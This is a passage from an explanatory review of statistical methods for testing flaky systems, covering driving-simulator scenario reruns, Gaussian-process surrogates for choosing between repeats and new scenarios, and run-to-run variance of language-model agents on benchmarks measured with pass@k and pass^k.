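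The four ten-run counts for BeamNG may leave out scenarios that failed every time, because all four are identical to the numbers of flaky scenarios in the earlier experiment. There should be many such scenarios, since 712 of 1,000 single runs failed for distance from other vehicles. If only 744 scenarios can fail at all, they must fail about 96% of the time on average. At that rate, more than 470 of them would fail all ten runs and not count as flaky.

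The ten-run counts for the CARLA autopilot are much larger than its numbers of flaky scenarios. They might be totals of the steps, out of 50 in each search, that came at or after the first failure. If so, the earlier flaky rates would predict roughly 700, 730, 900 and 580, not far from the paper's 611, 645, 888 and 489. But the paper doesn't describe such a count, and this explanation wouldn't account for the BeamNG figures.

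The ten-run version tried only 1,000 scenarios, so however the paper counted its failures, it can't have found more than 1,000 failing scenarios for any requirement, or 100 per 1,000 simulations. The single-run count is above 100 in seven of the ten rows, including all four for BeamNG. If the single-run column is a plain count of failing scenarios, single runs found more of them per simulation in those seven rows.

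The ten-run version also found more severe worst cases, as expected when a test keeps the worst of ten results for every scenario. The experiment does show that reruns can change a test's results, which was its main purpose. To find out whether repeats are a good use of the budget, the researchers would have had to run the single-run version on 10,000 different scenarios.

### Predicting which scenarios to rerun

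Most scenarios don't need ten runs, so Amini and colleagues trained classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort cases, to choose which ones to rerun. For every requirement, each run has a numerical score, such as the smallest distance between two cars. The researchers labelled a scenario "variable" if the spread of its scores for any requirement was more than 5% of the largest spread seen for that requirement.

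After the first run, one classifier uses the scenario's description and scores to predict whether the scenario is variable. If so, the tester runs the scenario again. A second classifier then uses the spread of the scores so far to predict whether to continue, up to a maximum of ten runs.

From a single run, the first classifier found 93% of the variable scenarios for the CARLA autopilot, 76% for Pylot and 93% for BeamNG. Of the scenarios it labelled variable, 89%, 92% and 100% respectively were. The paper's combined score for the CARLA autopilot is 85%, but it should lie between 89% and 93%, so at least one of the three figures is probably wrong.

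The researchers compared the classifiers with a simple rule that runs every scenario twice and keeps repeating a scenario only while the spread in its scores exceeds the 5% threshold. The table gives the number of simulations for 1,000 scenarios.

| Set-up | Ten runs each | Simple rule | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA autopilot | 10,000 | 5,323 | 4,420 |
| Pylot | 10,000 | 7,391 | 3,631 |
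| BeamNG autopilot | 10,000 | 4,153 | 4,396 |

The classifiers used 56% to 64% fewer simulations than running every scenario ten times. The worst cases they found were milder than those found with the full ten runs but more severe than those found with single runs. They used half as many simulations as the simple rule for Pylot and 17% fewer for the CARLA autopilot, but slightly more for BeamNG.

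These savings don't count the simulations used for training. For each set-up, the training data came from ten runs of 1,000 scenarios, or 10,000 simulations. At the savings in the table, a tester who would otherwise run every scenario ten times would have to test another 1,600 to 1,800 scenarios to save that many simulations. Amini and colleagues expect that a classifier may not work for a different simulator or driving system, so she might have to run new simulations to train another one.

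The classifiers also predict variation in the scores rather than failure. A car that passes another at four metres in some runs and six in others has a variable score but is in little danger of a collision. A tester who wants to find failing scenarios gains little from rerunning scenarios like this.

### Chosen scenarios or random miles

Random scenarios may not resemble real traffic, and testers can also choose scenarios deliberately. Developers of self-driving cars often prefer to test selected dangerous situations because demonstrating that serious accidents are rare would take millions or billions of ordinary miles. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) use a model from software testing to compare the two approaches. They treat ordinary driving as a random sequence of scenarios, each occurring as often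 as it does on the road.

Suppose the system has a single fault, which causes a failure in a fraction q of ordinary scenarios, and that engineers repair it completely once they see it. After B random tests, the fault is still there with probability (1 − q)^B. The expected failure probability is then

q(1 − q)^B.

If the tester instead divides the scenarios into m categories and gives each the same number of tests, whether this works better depends on where the fault lies. Suppose the fault affects only one category, which makes up a fraction w of ordinary driving, and causes a failure in a fraction d of that category's scenarios. Then q = wd. About wB tests fall in this category under random driving and B/m under the equal split, so the equal split is better roughly when w is below 1/m.

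An equal split of 1,000 tests across 20 categories gives each category 50 tests. If a fault makes one scenario in ten fail in a category that makes up 1% of driving, the equal split finds it 99.5% of the time and random driving only 63%. If the fault makes one scenario in 100 fail in a category that makes up 30% of driving, the equal split finds it about 40% of the time and random driving 95%.

When a fault is spread evenly over all categories, neither approach has an automatic advantage. Choosing scenarios then helps only if the chosen ones are more likely to trigger the fault than random ones.

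Zhao and colleagues also warn against judging a method by how many faults it finds. They cite an old study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing many such faults may improve safety less than fixing one that drivers encounter every few years.

In their model, each fully specified scenario either always fails or never fails. The same formulas hold for flaky scenarios if q and d are average failure probabilities and every test uses a new scenario.

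To estimate the overall failure rate from chosen scenarios, the tester has to multiply each category's failure rate by its share of real driving and add up the results. In the first example this gives 10% × 1%, or 0.1%. Without this weighting, the 1,000 tests would give about 0.5%, because 5% of them were in the dangerous category.

### When more simulation stops helping

A simulator can give a precise estimate that is inaccurate for real roads. Zhao and colleagues split the gap between simulated and real-world estimates into random error in the simulated tests, random error in the real tests, and the simulator's bias. Running more simulated tests reduces only the random error in those tests.

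In an invented example, 17 of 500 road tests (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated tests (2.25%) end in a near miss. The standard error of the difference between these rates is about 0.88 percentage points. Unlimited simulation would reduce it only to 0.81 points, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road tests. The tester would learn more about the simulator's accuracy from additional road tests.

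Running a scenario in a second simulator is another way to check a result. If a car crashes because of an error in one simulator's physics, the crash may recur in every repeated run there but not in a simulator with different physics. Preparing a second simulator can take a lot of work, however. Osikowicz and colleagues couldn't use TransFuser++ in MetaDrive without substantial changes, because the two simulators represent sensors and data differently.

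Flakiness also makes the check harder to interpret. In the running example, a scenario that has failed once has an expected failure probability of 0.4. Even if the second simulator were a perfect copy of the first, one check run would reproduce only 40% of the failures, so a tester who dismissed the rest would discard most of her real findings. Five check runs would reproduce 79% of the failures at least once.

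A less detailed simulator can instead serve as a cheap first test. Let μ be the share of scenarios that fail a full run, and let one cheap run cost a fraction c of a full run. The cheap simulator flags a fraction g of all scenarios, including a fraction r of those that would fail the full run. If the tester gives a full run only to flagged scenarios, each scenario costs c + g on average and yields a failure with probability rμ. Running everything in the full simulator yields μ per run, so the cheap test is worthwhile if

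r > c + g.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a screening run uses a twentieth of the testing budget of a full run and flags 60% of the scenarios that would fail and 10% of those that would pass. If 10% of scenarios would fail, it flags 15% of all scenarios. Screening then finds more failures for the same budget because the share of failures it flags (0.6) is well above its relative budget use plus the share of scenarios that need a full run (0.05 + 0.15). A budget of 1,000 full runs would cover 5,000 screening runs and 750 full runs and find 300 failing scenarios, compared with 100 without screening.

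The same simulator would barely improve an estimate of the failure rate. Of the 750 full runs, 40% would fail, but that share is so high only because the tester selected suspicious scenarios. She could instead choose scenarios for full runs at random and use the cheap results to adjust the average from the full runs. Even if cheap runs were free and unlimited, this would reduce the standard error by only about 9%, because the two simulators' results have a correlation of 0.42.

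## Repeating a scenario or trying a similar one

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 20 m ahead of a simulated car. A tester who has run this scenario once can repeat it or move the pedestrian to 22 m. The two scenarios are so alike that a run at 22 m also gives evidence about what happens at 20 m, and it covers a distance she hasn't tried. When scenarios differ only in numerical settings such as speed and distance, changing a number usually takes no extra work, so the choice depends on how much information each run adds.

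### Predicting the scenarios between the runs

A surrogate model is a fast statistical substitute for a slow simulator. The usual choice for this problem is a Gaussian process, which works best with scores rather than pass/fail verdicts. Here, the score is the distance left between the car and the pedestrian once the car has stopped, minus the required 2 m, so a negative score is a failure.

The tester gives the model the scenarios she has run, their scores, and the noise variance r, which is the variance of the score between runs of the same scenario. She also chooses a covariance function, which describes how closely the average scores of two scenarios are related. This relation usually weakens as their settings differ more. The model then predicts an average score for every scenario, run or not, and gives a variance that measures the prediction's uncertainty.

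With a single run, the calculation is short. Suppose that before testing, each scenario's average score has a variance of 1 around its expected value, and that one run scores d above expectation. For a scenario whose average score has correlation c with that of the tested one,

predicted average score = expected score + c × d/(1 + r)

remaining variance = 1 − c²/(1 + r).

For the tested scenario, c = 1 and the remaining variance is r/(1 + r). One run removes almost all the uncertainty if r is near zero, but when r is large, the model treats most of the gap between the result and its prediction as noise and changes the prediction only a little. With N runs, 1 + r becomes a matrix of the covariances between all pairs of runs, with the noise variances added along its diagonal.

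This assumes that chance affects each run independently. If the tester uses the same seed at neighbouring settings, chance may affect those runs in similar ways. *Gearing Gaussian process modeling and sequential design towards noisy simulators* (Binois, Fadikar and Stevens, 2024) describes models for such cases that take the seed as an additional input.

Repeating scenarios makes the calculation faster. If a scenario has a runs, the model can replace their results with the average and divide the single-run noise variance r by a. When the noise variances are known, this gives the same predictions as using every result separately. The matrix then has one row for each of the n distinct scenarios instead of one for each of the N runs. The computing time for the main step grows with the cube of the matrix size, so with five runs per scenario this step is about 125 times faster than if the same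 total number of runs each used a different scenario.

*Stochastic kriging for simulation metamodeling* (Ankenman, Nelson and Staum, 2010) applied this kind of model to simulators with random results. Kriging is an older name for Gaussian process prediction. Stochastic kriging estimates the noise in each scenario from repeated runs, then allocates runs in proportion to √(r × w), where w reflects how strongly a scenario's result affects predictions across the whole range. Neyman allocation, described earlier for a fixed set of tasks, uses √r instead.

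The tester has to choose all the scenarios beforehand and repeat each one to measure its noise. *Stochastic Kriging for Inadequate Simulation Models* (2018) recommends more than ten runs per scenario for this first stage. At eleven runs each, 90 scenarios would use 990 runs of a 1,000-run budget, many of them in places where the score hardly varies.

### Where the next run should go

Binois, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Replication or exploration?*, choose one run at a time instead. Their aim is to predict the average score accurately everywhere, so they minimise the integrated prediction error, which is the model's remaining variance added up over the whole range of settings. Once the noise and the covariance function are known, this variance depends on where the runs are but not on their scores. The tester can therefore calculate how much a run would help before paying for it:

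reduction at x = (remaining covariance between x and the candidate)² / (remaining variance at the candidate + r at the candidate).

Adding this up over all x gives the value of the candidate, whether it is a repeat or a new scenario.

In an example with invented figures, a tester has six versions of the pedestrian scenario, with distances of 18, 20, 22, 78, 80 and 82 m, and has run the 20 m and 80 m versions once each. At around 20 m the car always brakes as hard as it can, so the score has a standard deviation of only 0.1 m between runs. At around 80 m the car has time to slow down gently, and its stopping point has a standard deviation of 2 m. The noise variances are therefore 0.01 and 4. The correlation between average scores is 0.9 for distances 2 m apart, 0.81 for distances 4 m apart, and zero between the two groups.

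| Next run | Reduction in total variance |
|---|---|
| Repeat at 20 m | 0.013 |
| New scenario at 18 or 22 m | 0.189 |
| Repeat at 80 m | 0.349 |
| New scenario at 78 or 82 m | 0.339 |

The next run should be a repeat at 80 m in the noisy group. Most of the uncertainty in that group remains at all three distances, and 80 m is the middle one, so another run there improves the predictions on both sides. In the quiet group, the first run already removed 99% of the variance at 20 m, so a repeat would add almost nothing, and a run at a new distance is about 15 times as useful.

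After that repeat, the tester should try a new distance, because a first run at 78 or 82 m would reduce the total by 0.2504 and a third run at 80 m would reduce it by 0.2495. The differences within the noisy group are so small that either choice would do.

When preparation was free and scenarios were drawn at random from a pool, running each scenario once was always at least as good as repeating runs for estimating an average failure rate. Here, though, the tester picks the scenarios, and a central scenario can be more informative than one near the edge.

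Binois and colleagues express the comparison as a noise threshold for each possible new scenario. If the noise is at or above the threshold everywhere, repeating the best existing scenario is better than running any new one. After the first two runs in the example, the threshold at 78 m is 3.86. The actual noise variance of 4 is just above it, so the repeat is the better choice. At 18 m the threshold is below zero, so even a run with no noise would be worth less than the repeat. The condition can also hold when noise is the same everywhere, and most repeats then fall at the edges of the range.

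### Looking several runs ahead

Choosing the best single run each time can be shortsighted, because a new scenario tried now can also be repeated later. Binois and colleagues therefore compare plans for the next h + 1 runs. Each plan has one new scenario and h repeats, but the new scenario comes at a different point. If the best plan starts with the new scenario, the tester runs that scenario. Otherwise she runs the plan's first repeat and recalculates everything.

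With h = 3, only one of the four plans starts with a new scenario, so the rule favours repeats, but only slightly, because that plan can repeat the new scenario three times. In one of the paper's examples, the best plan was to repeat three different existing scenarios and then try a new one.

The researchers tested the rule on an artificial curve whose noise has a standard deviation of 2.1 in one part of the range and 0.1 in another. Most of the 500 runs went to the noisy part. A version that adjusted h as results came in was among the most accurate, although it used only 60 distinct scenarios and ran some of them up to 30 times.

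The best amount of repetition differed between two realistic simulators. The first simulates an epidemic and predicts the total number of days that people spend infected, given how many are infected and susceptible at the start. The standard deviation of its noise ranges from zero to about 90. With 500 runs, all versions predicted the average almost equally well, but those with more repeats better predicted the range of outcomes. Total computing time fell from 812 seconds with almost no repeats to 257 seconds with h = 2.

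The second simulator estimates a company's revenue under different rules for restocking parts, and has less noise relative to the differences between scenarios. The versions with few repeats were more accurate on this simulator. The self-adjusting version eventually matched the best of them, using an average of 1,086 distinct scenarios for 2,000 runs. A version that aimed for five runs per scenario used about 400 scenarios and took 183 minutes instead of 682, but its predictions were clearly worse. Wang and Haaland (2017), in *Controlling Sources of Inaccuracy in Stochastic Kriging*, similarly recommend balancing well-spread scenarios against repeats according to how large the noise is compared with the variation between scenarios.

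Repeating scenarios makes a model faster to fit, but this matters less when runs are slow. Five hundred driving simulations of five minutes each take almost 42 hours, so saving nine minutes of modelling is no reason to repeat scenarios. The saving matters much more when a run takes milliseconds. In the epidemic example in Binois and colleagues' 2024 review, fitting a model took 396 seconds for 2,500 scenarios run once each and 0.09 seconds for 25 scenarios run 100 times each. The predictions differed only slightly.

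Repeats also help measure the noise. In an artificial test with 200 runs, the 2019 paper's sequential method predicted average scores best, but a fixed grid of 40 scenarios with random numbers of repeats gave better estimates of the noise. A tester needs both the average score and the noise to work out a scenario's failure probability. A scenario with an average score of 1 m is very safe if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, but it fails about 31% of the time if the standard deviation is 2 m.

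### Looking for the boundary instead

The integrated prediction error gives every part of the range equal weight. In the pedestrian example, minimizing it means making the next run at 80 m, even if the car stops there with plenty of room. Suppose the model predicts an average score of 6 m at 80 m, with a standard deviation of 0.9 m. The true average is then almost certainly positive, and a more precise estimate won't change the verdict. If the model predicts 0.4 m at 22 m, with a standard deviation of 0.45 m, there is about a 19% chance that the true average is negative. The 22 m scenario is therefore the better next run for a tester who wants to find where the car becomes unsafe.

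Lyu, Binois and Ludkovski (2018), in *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation*, study this task, in which the aim is to put each scenario on the correct side of a threshold. The chance that the model has put a scenario on the wrong side is

Φ(−|m|/σ),

where m is the predicted average score relative to the threshold, σ is the standard deviation of the prediction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This chance is high close to the estimated boundary and in places with few runs nearby.

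*Adaptive Batching for Gaussian Process Surrogates* (Lyu and Ludkovski, 2020) adds rules for how often to repeat each scenario. Several pick the next scenario by maximising −|m| plus a multiple of σ, which favours scenarios that are near the boundary or still uncertain. One of these then picks the number of repeats from a set of values between 5 and 300. It takes the largest value that keeps σ at or above the current target, and if even five runs would push σ below the target, it halves the target. Early scenarios therefore get few runs, and later ones near the boundary get many. Another rule works in rounds, each time either giving a batch of runs to one new scenario or dividing the batch among existing ones, depending on which would reduce uncertainty near the boundary more.

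The table compares these two rules against running every scenario ten times, on artificial problems with two and six settings. The figures are averages over 50 trials.

| Problem | Rule | Distinct scenarios | On the wrong side | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two settings, 2,000 runs | Ten runs each | 200 | 1.9% | 119 |
| | Ladder | 38 | 1.8% | 9 |
| | Rounds | 34 | 2.0% | 14 |
| Six settings, 6,000 runs | Ten runs each | 600 | 3.0% | 1,935 |
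| | Ladder | 241 | 3.7% | 294 |
| | Rounds | 172 | 4.3% | 199 |

With two settings, using a fifth as many scenarios made no clear difference to accuracy. Six settings allow more possible scenarios, and the rules that repeated more made more errors there. When the researchers raised the budget for six settings to 30,000 runs, the rule that works in rounds almost matched the best fixed number of repeats (1.6% compared with 1.5%).

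Lyu and Ludkovski also adapted the 2019 paper's one-run-at-a-time method to finding boundaries and tested it on a version of the two-setting problem with more extreme noise. It spread 2,000 runs over about 1,000 scenarios and misclassified 3.2% of the range. Their own rules used 36 to 49 scenarios and misclassified 3.0% to 3.5%. Accuracy was nearly the same with two runs per scenario as with about 50, so on a smooth, noisy problem with few settings, repeating a scenario and running a very similar one are almost interchangeable. However, the one-run-at-a-time method took about two and a half hours of computing, while their own rules took a few seconds.

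A tester who also wants the overall failure rate can split her budget between finding the boundary and estimating the rate. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024) searches for the boundary until the model's estimate of the failure rate levels off and the search has found a minimum number of failures. It then uses the remaining runs to estimate the rate. In one example, the search stopped after 100 of the 150 runs.

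These methods find where the average score crosses the threshold. If the noise is symmetric, a scenario on that boundary fails half the time, but scenarios on the safe side can fail too. With normally distributed noise, a scenario fails 1% of the time when its average score is 2.33 noise standard deviations above zero. In the example, that margin is 0.23 m at the short distances and 4.7 m at the long ones. A tester who cares about 1% failure rates therefore has to look for a different boundary, which depends on the noise as well as the average. She will probably need many repeats, because she is estimating the tail of the score distribution.

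### Where similarity stops helping

All of this assumes that similar settings give similar average scores. Suppose the car brakes for pedestrians closer than 30 m and steers around those farther away. The average score may then jump at 30 m, but a model that assumes smooth changes will fit a gentle slope between runs at 28 m and 32 m. It can also miss a narrow band of failures between two passing scenarios and still have low estimated uncertainty there. In a 2024 review, Binois and colleagues list changes in behaviour across the range as an open problem. One remedy is to divide the range and fit a separate model to each part, but Robert Gramacy warns in *Chapter 10 Heteroskedasticity* of his textbook that this works less well when the response is smooth and noisy.

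Repeats are more useful when the failure rate could jump between similar scenarios. If the car passes at 29 m and fails at 31 m, its behaviour may change between the two distances, or both scenarios may fail half the time. More runs at 30 m won't easily separate these explanations, but repeating the original scenarios can help. If both fail half the time, three more runs of each will all match the first results only one time in 64. This test doesn't assume anything about how similar the two scenarios are.

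Scenarios that differ slightly in every setting also become less correlated as the number of settings grows. In many models, including the one Lyu and Ludkovski used, the correlation between two scenarios is the product of one factor per setting. If a small change in one setting gives a correlation of 0.9, changes of that size in six settings give 0.53, and in 20 settings 0.12. With 20 settings, a scenario that looks much like an old one may provide little information about it, and the tester needs far more scenarios to cover the range.

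Driving tests usually check several requirements at once, each with its own boundary. *Actively Learning Joint Contours of Multiple Computer Experiments* (2025) notes that few methods search for several boundaries together. Some settings, such as the type of vehicle, are categories with no natural order. *Active Learning of Computer Experiment with both Quantitative and Qualitative Inputs* (2025) extends boundary searches to mixtures of categories and numbers. In its simulated examples, choosing runs step by step located boundaries more accurately than choosing every run in advance.

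Similarity is harder still to judge when scenarios are written in ordinary language. "Delete the old files" and "Don't delete the old files" share almost all their words but mean opposite things, while two instructions with no words in common may mean the same thing. A program can turn each text into a list of numbers and measure the distance between the lists, but an agent need not have similar failure probabilities on texts that are close by this measure. Before using a run of one text in place of a repeat of another, the tester would have to check, on scenarios she has already run, that the agent fails at similar rates on nearby texts.

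## How much language-model agents vary from run to run

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then writes text that usually includes a command, such as a file search or a mouse click. A surrounding program, the scaffold, runs the command and adds the result to the history, which the model reads before its next step. Small differences can therefore build up, as they do in a driving simulator.

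For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents 60,000 times on SWE-bench Verified, with an average of about 31 tool calls per run. Scenarios in agent benchmarks are called tasks, and each of this benchmark's 500 tasks is to fix a reported problem in a software project. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, but repeated scores on it still show how much agents vary.

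### Where two runs part

Most pairs of runs differ almost immediately. For one of the models, DeepSWE-preview, the median pair in a simple scaffold first differed at the fifth token. Setting the temperature to zero only delayed this to token 56. This setting doesn't remove the rounding differences that Thinking Machines traced to the size of the server's batches.

In one example, two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. The task was to change the class that splits long lists into pages in the web framework Django. One run then planned to search for the class and looked only in the file presumed to contain it. The other planned to check the source code and searched a whole directory. The narrower search led to a patch in the wrong place that broke the program's syntax, while the wider one led to a correct repair.

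Some variation comes from outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists slow or overloaded web services, tool errors, retry and timeout rules, and test oracles that accept approximate matches. An agent that searches the live web may also find different pages on different days.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. They removed most of the models' own randomness by using temperature zero and routines whose results don't depend on batch size, so identical inputs should produce identical text. The results of one model, OpenCUA, still varied between runs. It succeeded in 25.9% of runs but solved only 18.0% of tasks in all three of its runs. The remaining variation probably began in the computer environment,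 where a slightly different screenshot is enough to change the model's input.

Having the agent follow the same plan in every run didn't remove the variation either. With the temperature set to zero, two of the three models solved more tasks than before, and the third solved fewer.

In customer-service tests, the user can vary too. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a second language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a purchase or change a flight. The customer model receives the same instructions in every run but words its messages differently. The shop's or airline's database always responds to a command in the same way, so the variation comes only from the text of the two models. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, in which the simulated user can also operate tools, for example while following technical advice. The user's tool use can then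 also differ between runs.

### Success at least once and success every time

If a program can check each attempt, as unit tests do for code, a user may need only one success in several attempts. A company that handles thousands of refunds needs the agent to succeed every time. Researchers use pass@k for the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds and pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, for the chance that all k succeed. With p as a task's failure probability,

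pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − p^k

pass^k = average over tasks of (1 − p)^k.

At k = 1, pass^k and pass@k both equal the average success rate. At larger k, they can differ between agents with the same average. Suppose two agents each have an average success rate of 50%, but one always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, while the other solves each task half the time. The first agent has a pass^4 of 0.5 and a pass@4 of 0.5. The second has a pass^4 of 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, and a pass@4 of 0.9375.

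Suppose one agent always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving any task on each run. One run per task can't tell them apart, because each will solve about 50 tasks in 100. Running just ten tasks twice almost certainly can, because the first agent will get the same result both times on every task, while the second has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so.

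To estimate the measures, a tester runs each task m times and counts the successes, c. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, with C(a, b) = 0 when b is larger than a, the estimates for one task are

pass@k: 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(m, k).

The second formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. All k runs in a group succeed with probability (1 − p)^k, so this share is correct on average. The first formula subtracts from one the share of groups in which every run failed. If a task succeeds in seven of ten runs, 35 of the 210 possible groups of four contain only successes, so the estimate of its pass^4 is 0.17.

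Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 0.7⁴, or 0.24, but this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. The corresponding shortcut for pass@k underestimates it, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains. If an agent succeeds at a task half the time and is run twice, the shortcuts average 0.375 for pass^2 and 0.625 for pass@2, while the true values are 0.25 and 0.75.

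The unbiased formulas need at least k runs per task, so estimating pass^5 takes at least five runs of each scenario. In the running example, pass^5 is 0.74. If preparing scenarios uses none of the budget, 1,000 runs estimate it with a standard error of 0.031 when the tester runs 200 scenarios five times each. Running 100 scenarios ten times each gives a standard error of at least 0.033. In this example, it is best to run each scenario only five times and use the rest of the budget for new scenarios.

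Either measure also gives the within-scenario variance:

pass@2 − pass@1 = pass@1 − pass^2 = average of p(1 − p).

In Yao and colleagues' 2024 tests, GPT-4o had an average success rate of about 61% on 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had the same chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, and if each task either always succeeded or always failed, it would have been about 61%. A stronger agent on OSWorld, built on GPT-5, had a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36%. Over ten runs per task, it therefore solved about 36% of the tasks every time, never solved about 22%, and solved the other 42% only some of the time.

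### Repeating a whole benchmark

Most published scores come from one round, meaning one run of every task. Bjarnason and colleagues did ten rounds with each of 12 set-ups, which covered every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation between rounds.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
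|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Each set-up's best and worst rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. This gap tends to widen with more rounds, so the standard deviation is a better guide to how far a single score can be trusted.

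Temperature zero didn't reduce the standard deviation in any set-up. The standard deviation was higher in four of the six pairs, but an estimate from ten rounds is uncertain by about a quarter, so this is weak evidence that temperature zero makes scores less stable. Temperature zero had a much clearer effect on DeepSWE-preview's average, which fell by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. A tester who lowers the temperature to make results repeatable may therefore test a much worse agent than the one people will use.

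Variation between runs also depends on the scaffold. Giving Devstral-2 five attempts instead of one raised its score by 24.9 points in R2E-Gym at temperature zero, but by only 12.7 points in nano-agent at the recommended temperature of 0.2. A measurement of variation therefore applies to a model in a particular scaffold, and anyone who changes the scaffold should measure it again.

An agent's total score can stay nearly constant between rounds of testing even when its results on individual tasks change. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports scores from 17.3% to 18.7% over six rounds of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. The agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once, almost twice as many as in any single round. The difference between its pass@2 and pass@1 gives a within-scenario variance of 0.0595, which would normally produce a standard deviation of about 1.4 points between rounds. The observed standard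 deviation was only 0.49 points, so another six rounds would probably have varied more.

If σ is the standard deviation between rounds and Δ the true difference between two agents, the number of rounds that each agent needs is about

2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With σ = 1.5 points, a two-point difference takes nine rounds per agent, or 9,000 runs for both agents together, and a one-point difference takes 36 rounds per agent. These rounds help determine which agent is better on those 500 tasks, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about how the agents compare on new tasks.

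A comparison on a single task can require even more repeats. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that, on its task, detecting a model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version, and telling coding agents apart takes 39 to 113 runs of each. The result still might not hold for a second task.

### How much of the variance lies between tasks

Mustahsan and colleagues measured the intraclass correlation, ρ, for agents that answer questions using web search. They used the benchmarks GAIA, whose questions come in three levels of difficulty, and FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. Each agent answered each question 64 times. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

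| Questions | Model with search | Correct | ρ | Within-scenario variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 (53) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.078 |
| | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.054 |
| GAIA level 2 (86) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.061 |
| | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.064 |
| GAIA level 3 (26) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.044 |
| | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.094 |
| FRAMES (50) | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 0.063 |
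| | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 0.089 |

Six other models, some without search, had ρ between 0.617 and 0.713 on FRAMES. If preparing a question uses as much of the budget as ten runs, the best number of runs per question for estimating average accuracy is 1.7 at the highest ρ in the table and 4.8 at the lowest.

On level 3, GPT-5's answers varied more than twice as much from run to run as GPT-4o's. Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless interpret the rise in ρ, from 0.304 for GPT-4o to 0.629 for GPT-5, as a sign that GPT-5 is more consistent. But ρ is the share of total variance that comes from differences between questions, and it rose only because those differences grew even more than the run-to-run variance. GPT-4o had little variance of either kind because it failed nearly all of these questions. A tester who wants to know how consistent an agent is should also look at the within-scenario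 variance or pass^k.

To measure ρ, the paper recommends 8 to 16 runs per question on levels 1 and 2, and at least 32 on level 3. For average accuracy, it recommends adding questions before adding runs. Even after 1,664 runs of GPT-5 in the paper's own tests, the 95% interval for accuracy on level 3 is still about ±16 percentage points, because there are only 26 questions.

The recommended numbers of runs may also be higher than necessary. The paper's estimate of ρ falls as runs are added, and the paper recommends adding runs until the estimate settles. But it calculates the between-scenario variance from the questions' average scores, which also contain some chance variation from the runs. That variation shrinks with more runs and can explain most of the fall. For GPT-5 on level 3, it would produce estimates of 0.686 with two runs and 0.659 with four, close to the paper's reported 0.686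 and 0.658. The pilot described earlier, with two runs per scenario, avoids this bias and leaves more of the budget for new questions.

### A new wording or a new user

Whether a reworded instruction counts as a repeat depends on what the tester wants to learn. If she wants to reproduce a failure, she should keep the wording the same, because a pass with different wording might mean only that the new wording is easier. To measure how often an agent will handle a request that each customer phrases differently, she should treat the wording as part of the chance variation and use a new one for each run if one is available for free.

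Suppose one wording in ten always makes the agent fail and the others never do. Ten runs with one randomly chosen wording have a 10% chance of revealing the problem, but ten runs with different wordings have a 65% chance. If the agent instead fails one time in ten on every wording, both plans have a 65% chance.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured ordinary repeats, runs where only the look of the screen changed, and runs with a rewritten instruction. Each cell in the table gives pass^1, then pass^3.

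| Model | Ordinary repeats | Cosmetic screen changes | Clarified instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6%, 45.4% | 56.1%, 41.6% | 68.1%, 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2%, 61.2% | 67.5%, 55.7% | 73.1%, 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8%, 35.7% | 51.6%, 35.5% | 55.5%, 38.2% |

With ordinary repeats, pass^3 was 9 to 15 points below pass^1. Changing the screen's appearance widened this gap by only 1 to 3 points, so most of the inconsistency was already present on identical screens, and a cosmetic change added little more variation for these agents than another repeat would. The comparison probably understates the effect of appearance, because one of the three runs in the cosmetic test used the unchanged screen.

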